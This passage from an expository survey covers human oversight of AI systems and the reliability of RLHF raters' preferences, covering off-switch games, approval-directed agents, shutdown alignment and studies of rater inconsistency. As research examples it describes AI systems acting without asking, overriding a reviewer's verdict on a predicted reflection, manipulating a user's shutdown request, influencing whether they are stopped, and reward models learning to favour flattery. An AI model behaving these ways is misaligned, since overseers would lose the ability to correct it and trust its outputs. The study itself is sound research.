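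The calculation assumes that the system is right about the 1%. If it wrongly puts the chance of a bad action at 0.1%, then with a cost of 100 it expects about 0.90 from acting and 0.88 from asking, so it acts, although asking would have been better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be difficult to correct. They do not recommend making it as uncertain as possible, because a system that is too unsure of its task is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done.

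The game also gives the robot the right aim from the start. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building a system that tries to serve a person's preferences is a difficult open problem. The result may therefore explain why a well-intentioned system would accept correction, but not how to build one. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that even a system with this aim might not defer, because it might not value learning or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. This uncertainty is particularly relevant to approvals, since people do not always stand by the choices they have recorded.

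### What the overseer can see

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows everything the robot knows, and her own preferences as well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

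| | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose an assistant asks a perfectly rational user for permission to run code, but she cannot see whether the code is older or newer. If the assistant always asks, she does best to refuse on a version 1.0 machine, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on a version 2.0 machine, where it is worth +2. The average result is +1. Her refusals on version 1.0 also block the older code, which works there. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking, and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to +1.75.

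If the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, it could safely leave every decision to her. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which the best policy defers to the person less often after she becomes better informed, or after the two gain a limited way to communicate.

A request for approval can itself be informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows this with a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket, which makes the expected value of the action −840. The operator cannot see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, and a safe retrieval is worth 430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and would not change her decision, so the robot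 goes ahead without asking. But if the two had a reliable understanding that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the request alone would make her stop it.

One argument against requiring approval for every action is that the agent can then no longer use a request as a warning, because a request for a dangerous retrieval looks the same as the hundred before it. To warn the operator, the agent would have to explain the danger in a way the operator could understand and had time to read.

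An approval also conveys little when the options seem alike to the overseer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person whose choice between two options is close to a coin toss when their values differ by too little for her to discern reliably. Even when she discerns every difference, her choices reveal only how she ranks the options, not how far apart they are. In the worked example, the system needed to know that distance, because asking was a mistake when a bad action meant a loss of 1 and the best choice when it meant a loss of 100. The system cannot tell from a bare "no" which case it is in.

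### Approval on reflection

In the off-switch game, the system treats approval as evidence of a preference and pursues that preference. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent guided by approval itself. This approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

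An approval-directed agent can do only what looks good both to itself and to the overseer. If it played chess, it would choose moves that she thinks are good and pass over brilliant ones that she would not appreciate. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected the agent's failures to be milder than those of a system with a wrongly specified goal. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will do a half-hearted job, whereas a system with the wrong goal may work against her and have reason to conceal it. A system that sought information about a person's preferences might also find a reason to dissect her brain, but an approval-directed agent would not do so if it predicted that she would object.

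The overseer's ratings have to convey how bad a mistake would be, which simply picking the best action does not do. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent crosses. If she would instead rate a detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it is not, the detour has the higher expected rating, so the agent takes it.

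Christiano's definition refers to considered approval, but developers can record only actual approval, which people often give within seconds. An agent trained to maximise actual approval may find actions that people like because they have misunderstood them. An agent that correctly predicted considered approval would avoid those actions, but to learn to do so it needs some evidence of where the two kinds of approval differ, which a record of hasty verdicts doesn't provide. Developers could collect this evidence by asking people to review a sample of their approvals with more time and information. It is also unclear how long people should reflect. Christiano worried that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, and preferred something closer to what the person would say after a few hours of thought.

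A system that follows considered approval may also override the reviewer's actual verdict. If a benefits system acts on its prediction of what the reviewer would approve on reflection, it may pay a claim she has just rejected because it expects her to change her mind. Her verdict would then have no effect, although the decision would reflect her considered preference if the prediction was right. On Christiano's account, the system would normally avoid this because it can predict that people tend to disapprove of actions that take control away from them. But this safeguard also depends on a prediction, and the reviewer can test it only if the system lets some of her rejections stand when it expects her to change her mind.

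*MONA* (2025) is a method for training agents on the overseer's actual approval of each step. The agent learns to maximise the step's immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later results do not affect the score, so the agent is likely to learn only planning that makes sense to the overseer. Her judgement therefore has a great deal of influence, even when she is mistaken, since training reinforces any step that she wrongly believes to be useful.

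### Obeying a person and serving her interests

A person's instructions can conflict with her interests even when the system understands both. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that a system can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on the underlying preferences it infers than by following her literal instructions. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt formally distinguish obeying a person from serving her interests when the instruction is a request to shut down.

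They call a system obedient if

P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1

The term "do" means imagining that the person makes a request, whether or not she would in fact have made it. Obedience therefore gives her complete counterfactual influence over whether the system stops, whether or not stopping is wise. The person is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off with the system stopped. The system is cautious if stopping it leaves her no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system does the person no harm on average if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that she is vigilant.

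A system can also serve her interests without obeying her. Carey and Everitt call a system "shutdown aligned" if it stops whenever she would be better off with it stopped, whatever she asks. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user into making the wrong request and then does the opposite. It meets the definition because it ends the conversation when that is good for her. The example also shows that counterfactual influence alone is a flawed test of oversight, since her request determines what the chatbot does even though it does the opposite of what she asks.

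Carey and Everitt show what is wrong with this chatbot by asking what would happen if the user changed her mind. If she came to want simply to be obeyed, the chatbot would be worth −1 to her, whereas shutting it down would be worth 0. They call a system non-obstructive if, after such changes, it leaves her at least as well off as shutting it down would. Their main theorem is that a system is non-obstructive under every change in her values and behaviour that preserves her vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures that she is vigilant.

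This is a good reason to prefer obedience to a system's own view of a person's interests, but the conditions are demanding. Vigilance is relative to what the person knows, so Tong's warehouse operator could be vigilant and still let the stack fall, if letting the robot continue was the better choice given her information. And to verify vigilance and caution exactly, a designer would need to know the person's utility function. The designer could then build a system to maximise that function, and would have much less need for the person's instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge the problem and suggest approximations, such as favouring actions whose effects are small or reversible.

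### Norms instead of preferences

These accounts all aim to serve what the overseer wants, now or on reflection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, that these preferences shift with time and context, and that some of them are morally unacceptable. In their view, an AI system should meet normative standards suited to its social role, and the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It would not assume it knows what a user wants, would leave hard choices to the user, and might refuse to help the user harm others.

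Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still find a use for ratings. When a rater compares two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, she is usually judging how well each meets that criterion, not reporting which one she would like to receive. A system can learn the criterion from her choices. A paid rater comparing answers to a stranger's question may have no personal stake in the answer, but she can still judge whether it is accurate.

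On this view, the target is a shared standard, and an overseer's approval is more like testimony about it, which other people can check and correct. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the overseer is the authority on U because U is her own utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their pooled ratings will almost certainly cause harm, however sincere the ratings are. They suggest choosing annotators from among the people most affected. By the same reasoning, the problem with the racist who overrode university admissions was that his preference was no evidence of what an admissions system should do.

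The argument against treating recorded preferences as the final standard succeeds, but preferences still matter even if we accept it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a good assistant has to learn what each user wants, and that matching preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. For wider tasks, somebody has to decide the standard. People who disagree about which outputs they prefer will often disagree about the standard too, and proposing that they negotiate does not show that they will agree.

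Approvals must still be informative when the target is a standard rather than the overseer's own preferences. If "good" in the worked example means "meets the standard", every number stays the same. An overseer who approves 86% of substandard outputs is as poor a guide to the standard as she was to her own preferences.

People's standards also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which draws on this argument, observes that RLHF and similar methods fix the signal when developers collect the data, so the deployed model optimises for people's judgements at that time. Someone who later changes her mind cannot influence the model this way until developers collect new judgements and retrain it.

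### The power to stop without a settled preference

Oversight can also be defended without assuming that approvals express a stable preference. *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. This definition doesn't specify why anyone would press the button. Even so, the task is hard. The paper proves that agents which satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

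One reason to want such a button is that it need not rely on the system's opinion of its overseer. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because its own calculation favours deferring. The system that put the chance of a bad action at 0.1% stopped asking because it underestimated that chance, and people most need to be able to stop a system when it makes this kind of mistake. The button is also useful to people who have not made up their minds. Someone who cannot say what she wants from a research agent may still recognise that it is deleting her files. She may also form a view later, or a colleague with a clearer view may take over. Carey and Everitt's theorem supports this argument, because obedience protects people across many possible changes in their values without anyone having to know in advance which will happen.

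However, the theorem excludes changes that make the person less vigilant. If she presses the button at random, the calculation for a random overseer applies again, and her interventions are worth no more than letting the system act or switching it off, whichever is better. She doesn't need a settled preference about the output, but when she uses the button she has to be better than chance at recognising that stopping is better than continuing.

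How much better depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does. Carey and Everitt note that abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off a system that has handed its work to other agents may achieve nothing. A benefits payment is easier to hold back, since the office can release it later. Suppose a mistaken rejection in the worked example only delayed a good action, reducing its value by a tenth, and the delay was long enough to find out which rejections were right. Asking the same unreliable overseer would then be better than acting once the loss from a bad action was slightly more than 2, instead of 21.

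## Do people who rate AI outputs have preferences to report?

RLHF assumes that a preference lies behind each rating, but survey researchers found long ago that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a great deal when researchers add a "don't know" option. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on this work to argue that AI developers should check whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

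Other people form a view only while answering. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose option A over option B yet give B the higher score when they have to put a number on each. Psychologists explain such reversals by saying that people construct their preferences as they answer, from whatever the question draws their attention to. This would also explain why people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference can still be real in the sense used here, provided the person would construct the same one if the choice were put in an equivalent form.

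People are also poor at recognising what determined their choice. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they attributed their choice to differences they believed they had seen. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure called choice blindness, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made.

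### Swapping raters' choices

Wu applied Johansson's method to RLHF. Fifty online workers each picked the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public training dataset. Immediately after four of the 20 choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none.

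One participant compared two answers to the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the one that explained the association with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu made each swap after the participant had chosen, so the 91% shows how weakly people held on to a choice, not what share of labels are wrong.

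The justifications suggest that many participants had some basis for their choice. In 42 of the 200 cases (21%), the reason came from the text that the participant had rejected. In 69 cases (34.5%), it still fitted the text that the participant had chosen, although only the other text was on the screen. A further 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either text. These could be non-attitudes, but they could also come from people who wanted to finish quickly. (Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.)

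Nine participants who had let all four swaps pass described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, so some noticed more than they reported at the time. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, since a rater who notices a wrong label and says nothing leaves it in the data. But noticing the swap suggests that she had a preference, because she had to know what she had chosen.

Participants in Wu's study agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, when guessing would have produced 50%. Over about 1,000 choices, that difference is unlikely to be luck, but the agreement is weak. If both groups of raters were independently trying to recognise the same better answer and were equally good at it, this rate would mean that each picked it about 67% of the time. But two people with firm, different tastes also disagree, so comparing raters cannot show whether their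 preferences are weak or just different, which would require asking the same rater the same question twice.

### Asking the same rater again

Few RLHF datasets can be used to check whether a rater is consistent, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same rater had scored similar items. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries conversed with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. In *PluriHarms* (2026), raters in the United States judged how harmful prompts were without seeing any model's response.

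Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts by using a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measuring how closely the lists matched. Two identical prompts have a similarity of 1. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM but lowered the threshold to 0.7 for PluriHarms, because its raters never scored the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if one rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the score differences within raters. By this standard, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

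Both rates overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, the rater scored two different answers and may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix gives an even higher rate, 54.9% of 43,933 PRISM pairs, but a pool that large probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which raters had good reason to score differently.

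The problem is clearer in PluriHarms, where the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of these pairs differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, while its partner asks for abuse that lasts for days, with the injuries described. These four pairs supply 392 of the observations. In 106 of them, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought she should, yet these cases are included in the 35.7% inconsistency rate. The rate falls to about 17% if we count only cases where the rater scored equivalent prompts more than 15 points apart (82) or scored the milder prompt as clearly more harmful (31).

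The three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent are the best evidence on wording:

| Request | Average harm score, one wording | Average harm score, other wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where senior people at Goldman Sachs studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to take an app apart to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

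One rater scored one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. But the average score also fell by 15 points from the first version, which asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, to the second, which asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some raters may have read the second as a question about running a plant at high output, so the two versions are perhaps not equivalent. The app request is more convincing evidence of inconsistency. Its two versions had almost the same average, so raters in general found neither worse, yet more than a fifth of them scored the two over 30 points apart. Raters were much more consistent on the Goldman Sachs question, which hardly anyone found harmful.

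### The repeated exchanges

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The most striking is a user's "Hello", to which the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One participant rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

- They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting and a correct answer about geocaching that one person scored 89 and 15.
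- They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. One participant gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive.
- They attributed 4 (9%) to faults in the measurement, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that merely repeated the prompt.
- They considered 1 (2%) a real preference that had not yet settled.

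These percentages don't measure how often raters have non-attitudes, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. A participant who gave "Hello" the same score three times would not have been included.

The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, which is largely why they classed greetings as non-attitudes. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, this way. They regard this pattern as support for their categories, but their method made it likely from the start. They classed none of the four value-laden cases as non-attitudes. The clearest examples of raters with nothing to report therefore concern small talk and simple facts, which matter least for teaching a model about values.

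Even the scores for the greeting may reflect a stable opinion. PRISM gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so someone who thought the greeting was fine every time could have given it 100 once because nothing was wrong with it and 50 another time because nothing was special about it. The 10 is harder to explain. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider is more demanding than a simple choice, which adds noise to each person's ratings.

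The ratings were also probably not all made on separate occasions. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the participant rated two answers from the same model together, and these could be identical. Several of the 44 cases look like this. One prompt, for example, argued that "Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person", which a participant is unlikely to have typed in two separate conversations. Someone who sees two identical answers may rate one lower because she assumes she has to pick a winner. The difference in her scores would then be due to confusion about the task, not a change of opinion.

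### Whether inconsistent raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency affects the combined result. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of her scores within the theme by the variance expected if her scores were grouped at random. A ratio well below 1 means she scored prompts on the same theme alike, and the researchers treat a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers also repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and had the majority decide whether it was harmful. They report that leaving out the raters with high ratios flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

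However, the ratio does not measure self-contradiction. Prompts about privacy can range from an innocent question to a request for help with stalking, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have a higher ratio than one who considers them all dangerous. The filter may therefore remove some of the more discerning raters, and it would be no surprise if those who remained were stricter.

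The 18.6% is also uncertain. According to an appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the raters with low ratios voted, and for 11 when only those with high ratios voted. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, the filter flipped about 11% of verdicts. A randomly chosen half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, so we would need to know how many more the filter flips.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters for consistency would produce a better model, but their result shows that it can change the standard a model learns, in this case by making it stricter. They also found that most raters' scores varied less within themes than they would under random grouping. Even if the scores were noisy, they had some structure, which one would not expect if raters had no views about harm.

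### Four tests of consistency

For future datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers build in four tests. Each puts an equivalent question to the same rater and compares her answers. For a set of n repeated items with scores r₁ and r₂, her consistency is

consistency = (number of items with |r₁ − r₂| ≤ τ) / n

where τ is the difference the tester tolerates, for example 15 points on a 100-point scale. For a choice between two answers, she has to choose the same one again.

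| Test | What changes between the two questions | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Only the occasion | A non-attitude |
| Wording | The phrasing, but not the content | A preference constructed from the phrasing |
| Order | The order in which the answers appear | Careless reading, or attachment to whichever came first |
| Related items | The item, but not the value at stake | No settled position on that value |

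The test over time is the cheapest. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items after they first appear and preferably in another session, so that she doesn't just repeat a score she remembers. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

All four tests can miss differences in how raters understand the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may still rate consistently. A developer who compares their ratings will see a disagreement about values, when they may only disagree about what "helpful" means. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to particular items.

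A rater can also pass the tests without making a judgement. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pick it again next week, even if the order of the answers is reversed. A rater who does have a view can fail, since she may have learned something between the two sessions or may be torn between two sound considerations. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores, so they had to rely on the content to tell them apart.

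### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also rate the same outputs differently because they have different beliefs about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

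Participants who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairings of one participant from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious more often than the other would, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers given with extreme confidence, so it provides little evidence about hesitant raters. It is also uncertain whether the effect carries over to ratings of text.

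This kind of variation doesn't mean the raters lacked preferences. Someone who thinks a car steers badly has good reason to want it to drive cautiously. But the label records which clip she preferred, not what she believed about the car. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. A rater who assumes the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road, but if developers train an imperfect car on her preference, it may go over the edge. Her preference was real, but it was about a more capable car than the one she was training. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about the system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals while they rate.

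### How much inconsistency a preference allows

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. Their data support this, since raters' answers were most stable on the question that almost nobody found harmful. This is evidence against the general claim that raters have no preferences to report. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons, which also occur in training data, and a developer can't tell from the label alone which comparisons were close.

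Inconsistent choices can also come from a preference that is weak but real. Suppose that a rater would choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time. If she makes the choice twice, independently, she gives the same answer with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

A rater who prefers answer A but chooses it only 75% of the time will contradict herself 37.5% of the time when she judges the same pair twice. The RLHF formula can still represent her preference, since a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two answers' scores. A majority of five such raters, voting independently, would choose A about 90% of the time. Raters who choose at random do limited harm, because their choices pull the estimated gap towards zero without favouring either answer. Wu had to swap between a sixth and a third of the labels at random before the reward signal halved.

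This reply shows that a rater can contradict herself and still have a preference. It also shows that a short test reveals little about one person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. If a rater chooses between two answers on 20 items and later repeats them, picking at random each time, she will match her earlier answers between 6 and 14 times in about 96% of tests. Someone with a 75% preference on every item will match 12 or 13 times on average. A developer could not reliably tell these two people apart, although the difference would show up across many raters.

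The reply fails where the 75% comes from something irrelevant. If three-quarters of raters call a request harmful because of a technical word in it, asking more raters makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that a model of random noise does not solve this problem. How serious it is depends on how much such features influence people in practice, and the order of answers can have little influence. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people talk to four chatbots and then rank them, with their positions on the screen randomised. Participants ranked the chatbot in the last position best 28.6% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. Position had a far greater effect when people chose between identical stockings, which gave them no other basis for choosing.

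*PRISM-X* also contains some of the better evidence that people's preferences last. Its 530 participants had taken part in the original PRISM study two years earlier, when each wrote a short statement of how an AI model should behave. When they saw their statements again, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But this is a lenient test, because agreeing with a statement you know is yours is easier than writing the same thing again, and choice blindness experiments have shown that people will even defend choices they never made. The statements were also general, and in the original study the priorities people gave in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers.

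Asking people for their preferences in two ways is a stricter test. The *PRISM-X* participants both scored and ranked four chatbots. They ranked their highest-scoring chatbot first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Across all pairs of chatbots, scores and ranks gave the same order roughly 79% of the time, ignoring ties. Someone who made two independent choices from each pair, favouring the same chatbot with 88% probability each time, would be equally consistent. The participants' true preferences may be weaker, because they gave both answers in the same session and could remember the first. Still, people who answered at random would not agree with themselves this often. In nearly a third of trials, though, the favourite depended on the method, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic would have predicted.

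Inattention may explain some of the inconsistency. Wu's vague justifications and the high scores for answers that merely repeated the prompt are both consistent with this. Dandekar and colleagues kept only 146 of their 259 participants after quality checks, which required people to say with extreme confidence that they strongly preferred normal driving to crashing into a guardrail or running a red light. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Inattention therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a rater can pass an obvious check and still skim later items.

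A rater who did not read the answers has no real preference to report, and neither does one who read them and had no view. The difference matters to a developer who wants better labels, because more time and better pay may help a rater who is skimming but will not give her an opinion about "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving such exchanges out or letting raters answer that they cannot judge.

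## Do raters' preferences change how the trained model behaves?

A rater's choice affects a chatbot only by way of a training process that she never sees. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether his business plan is sound. Answer A points out a flaw, answer B praises the plan, and the rater picks A. Before training on her choice, the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5. The RLHF formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, turns these scores into a probability that she would pick A:

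P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Here the loss is about 0.97. Training reduces it by raising A's score or lowering B's, and the size of the adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, or 0.62. If she had picked B, the scores would have moved the other way, and the adjustment would have been proportional to only 0.38, because the reward model already gave B the higher probability. Her choice therefore sets the direction in which the scores move, and they move further when the model gave that choice a low probability.

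Adjusting the reward model to fit raters' choices also changes its scores for similar answers that nobody has rated. Developers then have the chatbot answer many prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and applies a similar loss to the chatbot itself, making the answer raters chose more probable relative to the one they rejected.

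Some ratings never affect the final model. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes how developers buy ratings from vendors in weekly batches and expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of ratings never contribute to a final model. Companies also collect choices from people using their products, but some use these only to compare models. Even when raters could say how strongly they preferred an answer, developers have often kept only which answer they chose.

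### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Many of the labels that do enter training come from people who might answer differently another day. If their errors are random, the ranking usually survives. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B, and that 20% of all labels flip at random. The share of labels for A is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If a share p of the labels favor answer A, the reward model fits a score gap equal to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). When the share falls from 0.80 to 0.68, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so the model still scores A higher, but by less. If a fraction e of the labels flip, the observed share is ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½). With enough labels, the answer that most people prefer still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

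Now suppose that 40% of the people who would prefer A on reflection pick B because praise is pleasant to read, while everyone who prefers B picks B. A's share falls from 80% to 48%, and B wins. If the same number of labels, 32% of the total, had been flipped at random, A would still have won with about 61%. Collecting more ratings would only make the reward model score B above A more reliably. If raters favor praise in the same way across thousands of comparisons, the reward model can also learn to give praise a high score in general, and the chatbot may then praise plans that no rater has seen.

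### Wu's experiment with flipped labels

Wu tested how random labeling errors affect reward models by flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels in 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Wu trained two sizes of reward model on this data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then used 8,552 comparisons kept out of training to measure how much higher each model scored the answers raters had chosen than the ones they had rejected. The smaller model's average margin halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

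Developers commonly check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the chosen answer higher. Accuracy hardly changed at first. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, but it favored a different answer than a model trained on the original labels in 11% of the test comparisons. About 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Some results would probably also change between any two training runs, even with the same labels.

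A smaller margin does not necessarily reduce raters' influence. If every score halves, the same answer still scores highest. Halving the scores matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. There it has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the chatbot moves less towards what the raters chose.

To see what happens when a reward model selects outputs, Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The answers selected by the model trained with half the labels flipped scored no better than random picks, although its own scores for them kept rising as the sets grew.

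This result is expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about what raters chose. But it shows that the gains from selection depended on the raters' choices, since the texts and the training method were the same throughout. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the reward model trained on the original labels scored all the picks, including its own. Wu also did not use any of these reward models to train a chatbot.

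Even without information from raters, the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A developer with useless labels may therefore get a chatbot that is predictably long-winded.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons in which the two answers were closest, the signal was almost destroyed, while flipping the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. Wu finds this worrying because people seem most likely to lose track of their choices when the options are close. However, Wu reversed all of the close comparisons, whereas a rater who guesses would get about half of them right. Guessing only removes information from these comparisons, but reversing them trains the reward model on the opposite of what people chose. The result is better evidence about raters who share a bias on close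 comparisons than about raters who are unsure.

Reward models can exaggerate raters' leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' and people's rankings of pairs of answers that differed in features such as flattery, length or vagueness. Across all the features, the models' rankings conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of evaluations. Researchers found in 2024 that training a model on people's approval can make its outputs more convincing without making them more correct.

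### Training on different groups' ratings

Training the same model on different people's ratings and comparing the results is a more direct test of raters' influence than flipping labels. Flipping labels shows that a reward model depends on its labels, but no real group of raters chooses at random.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five of 1,761 answers to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings per group, and repeated this with seven base models.

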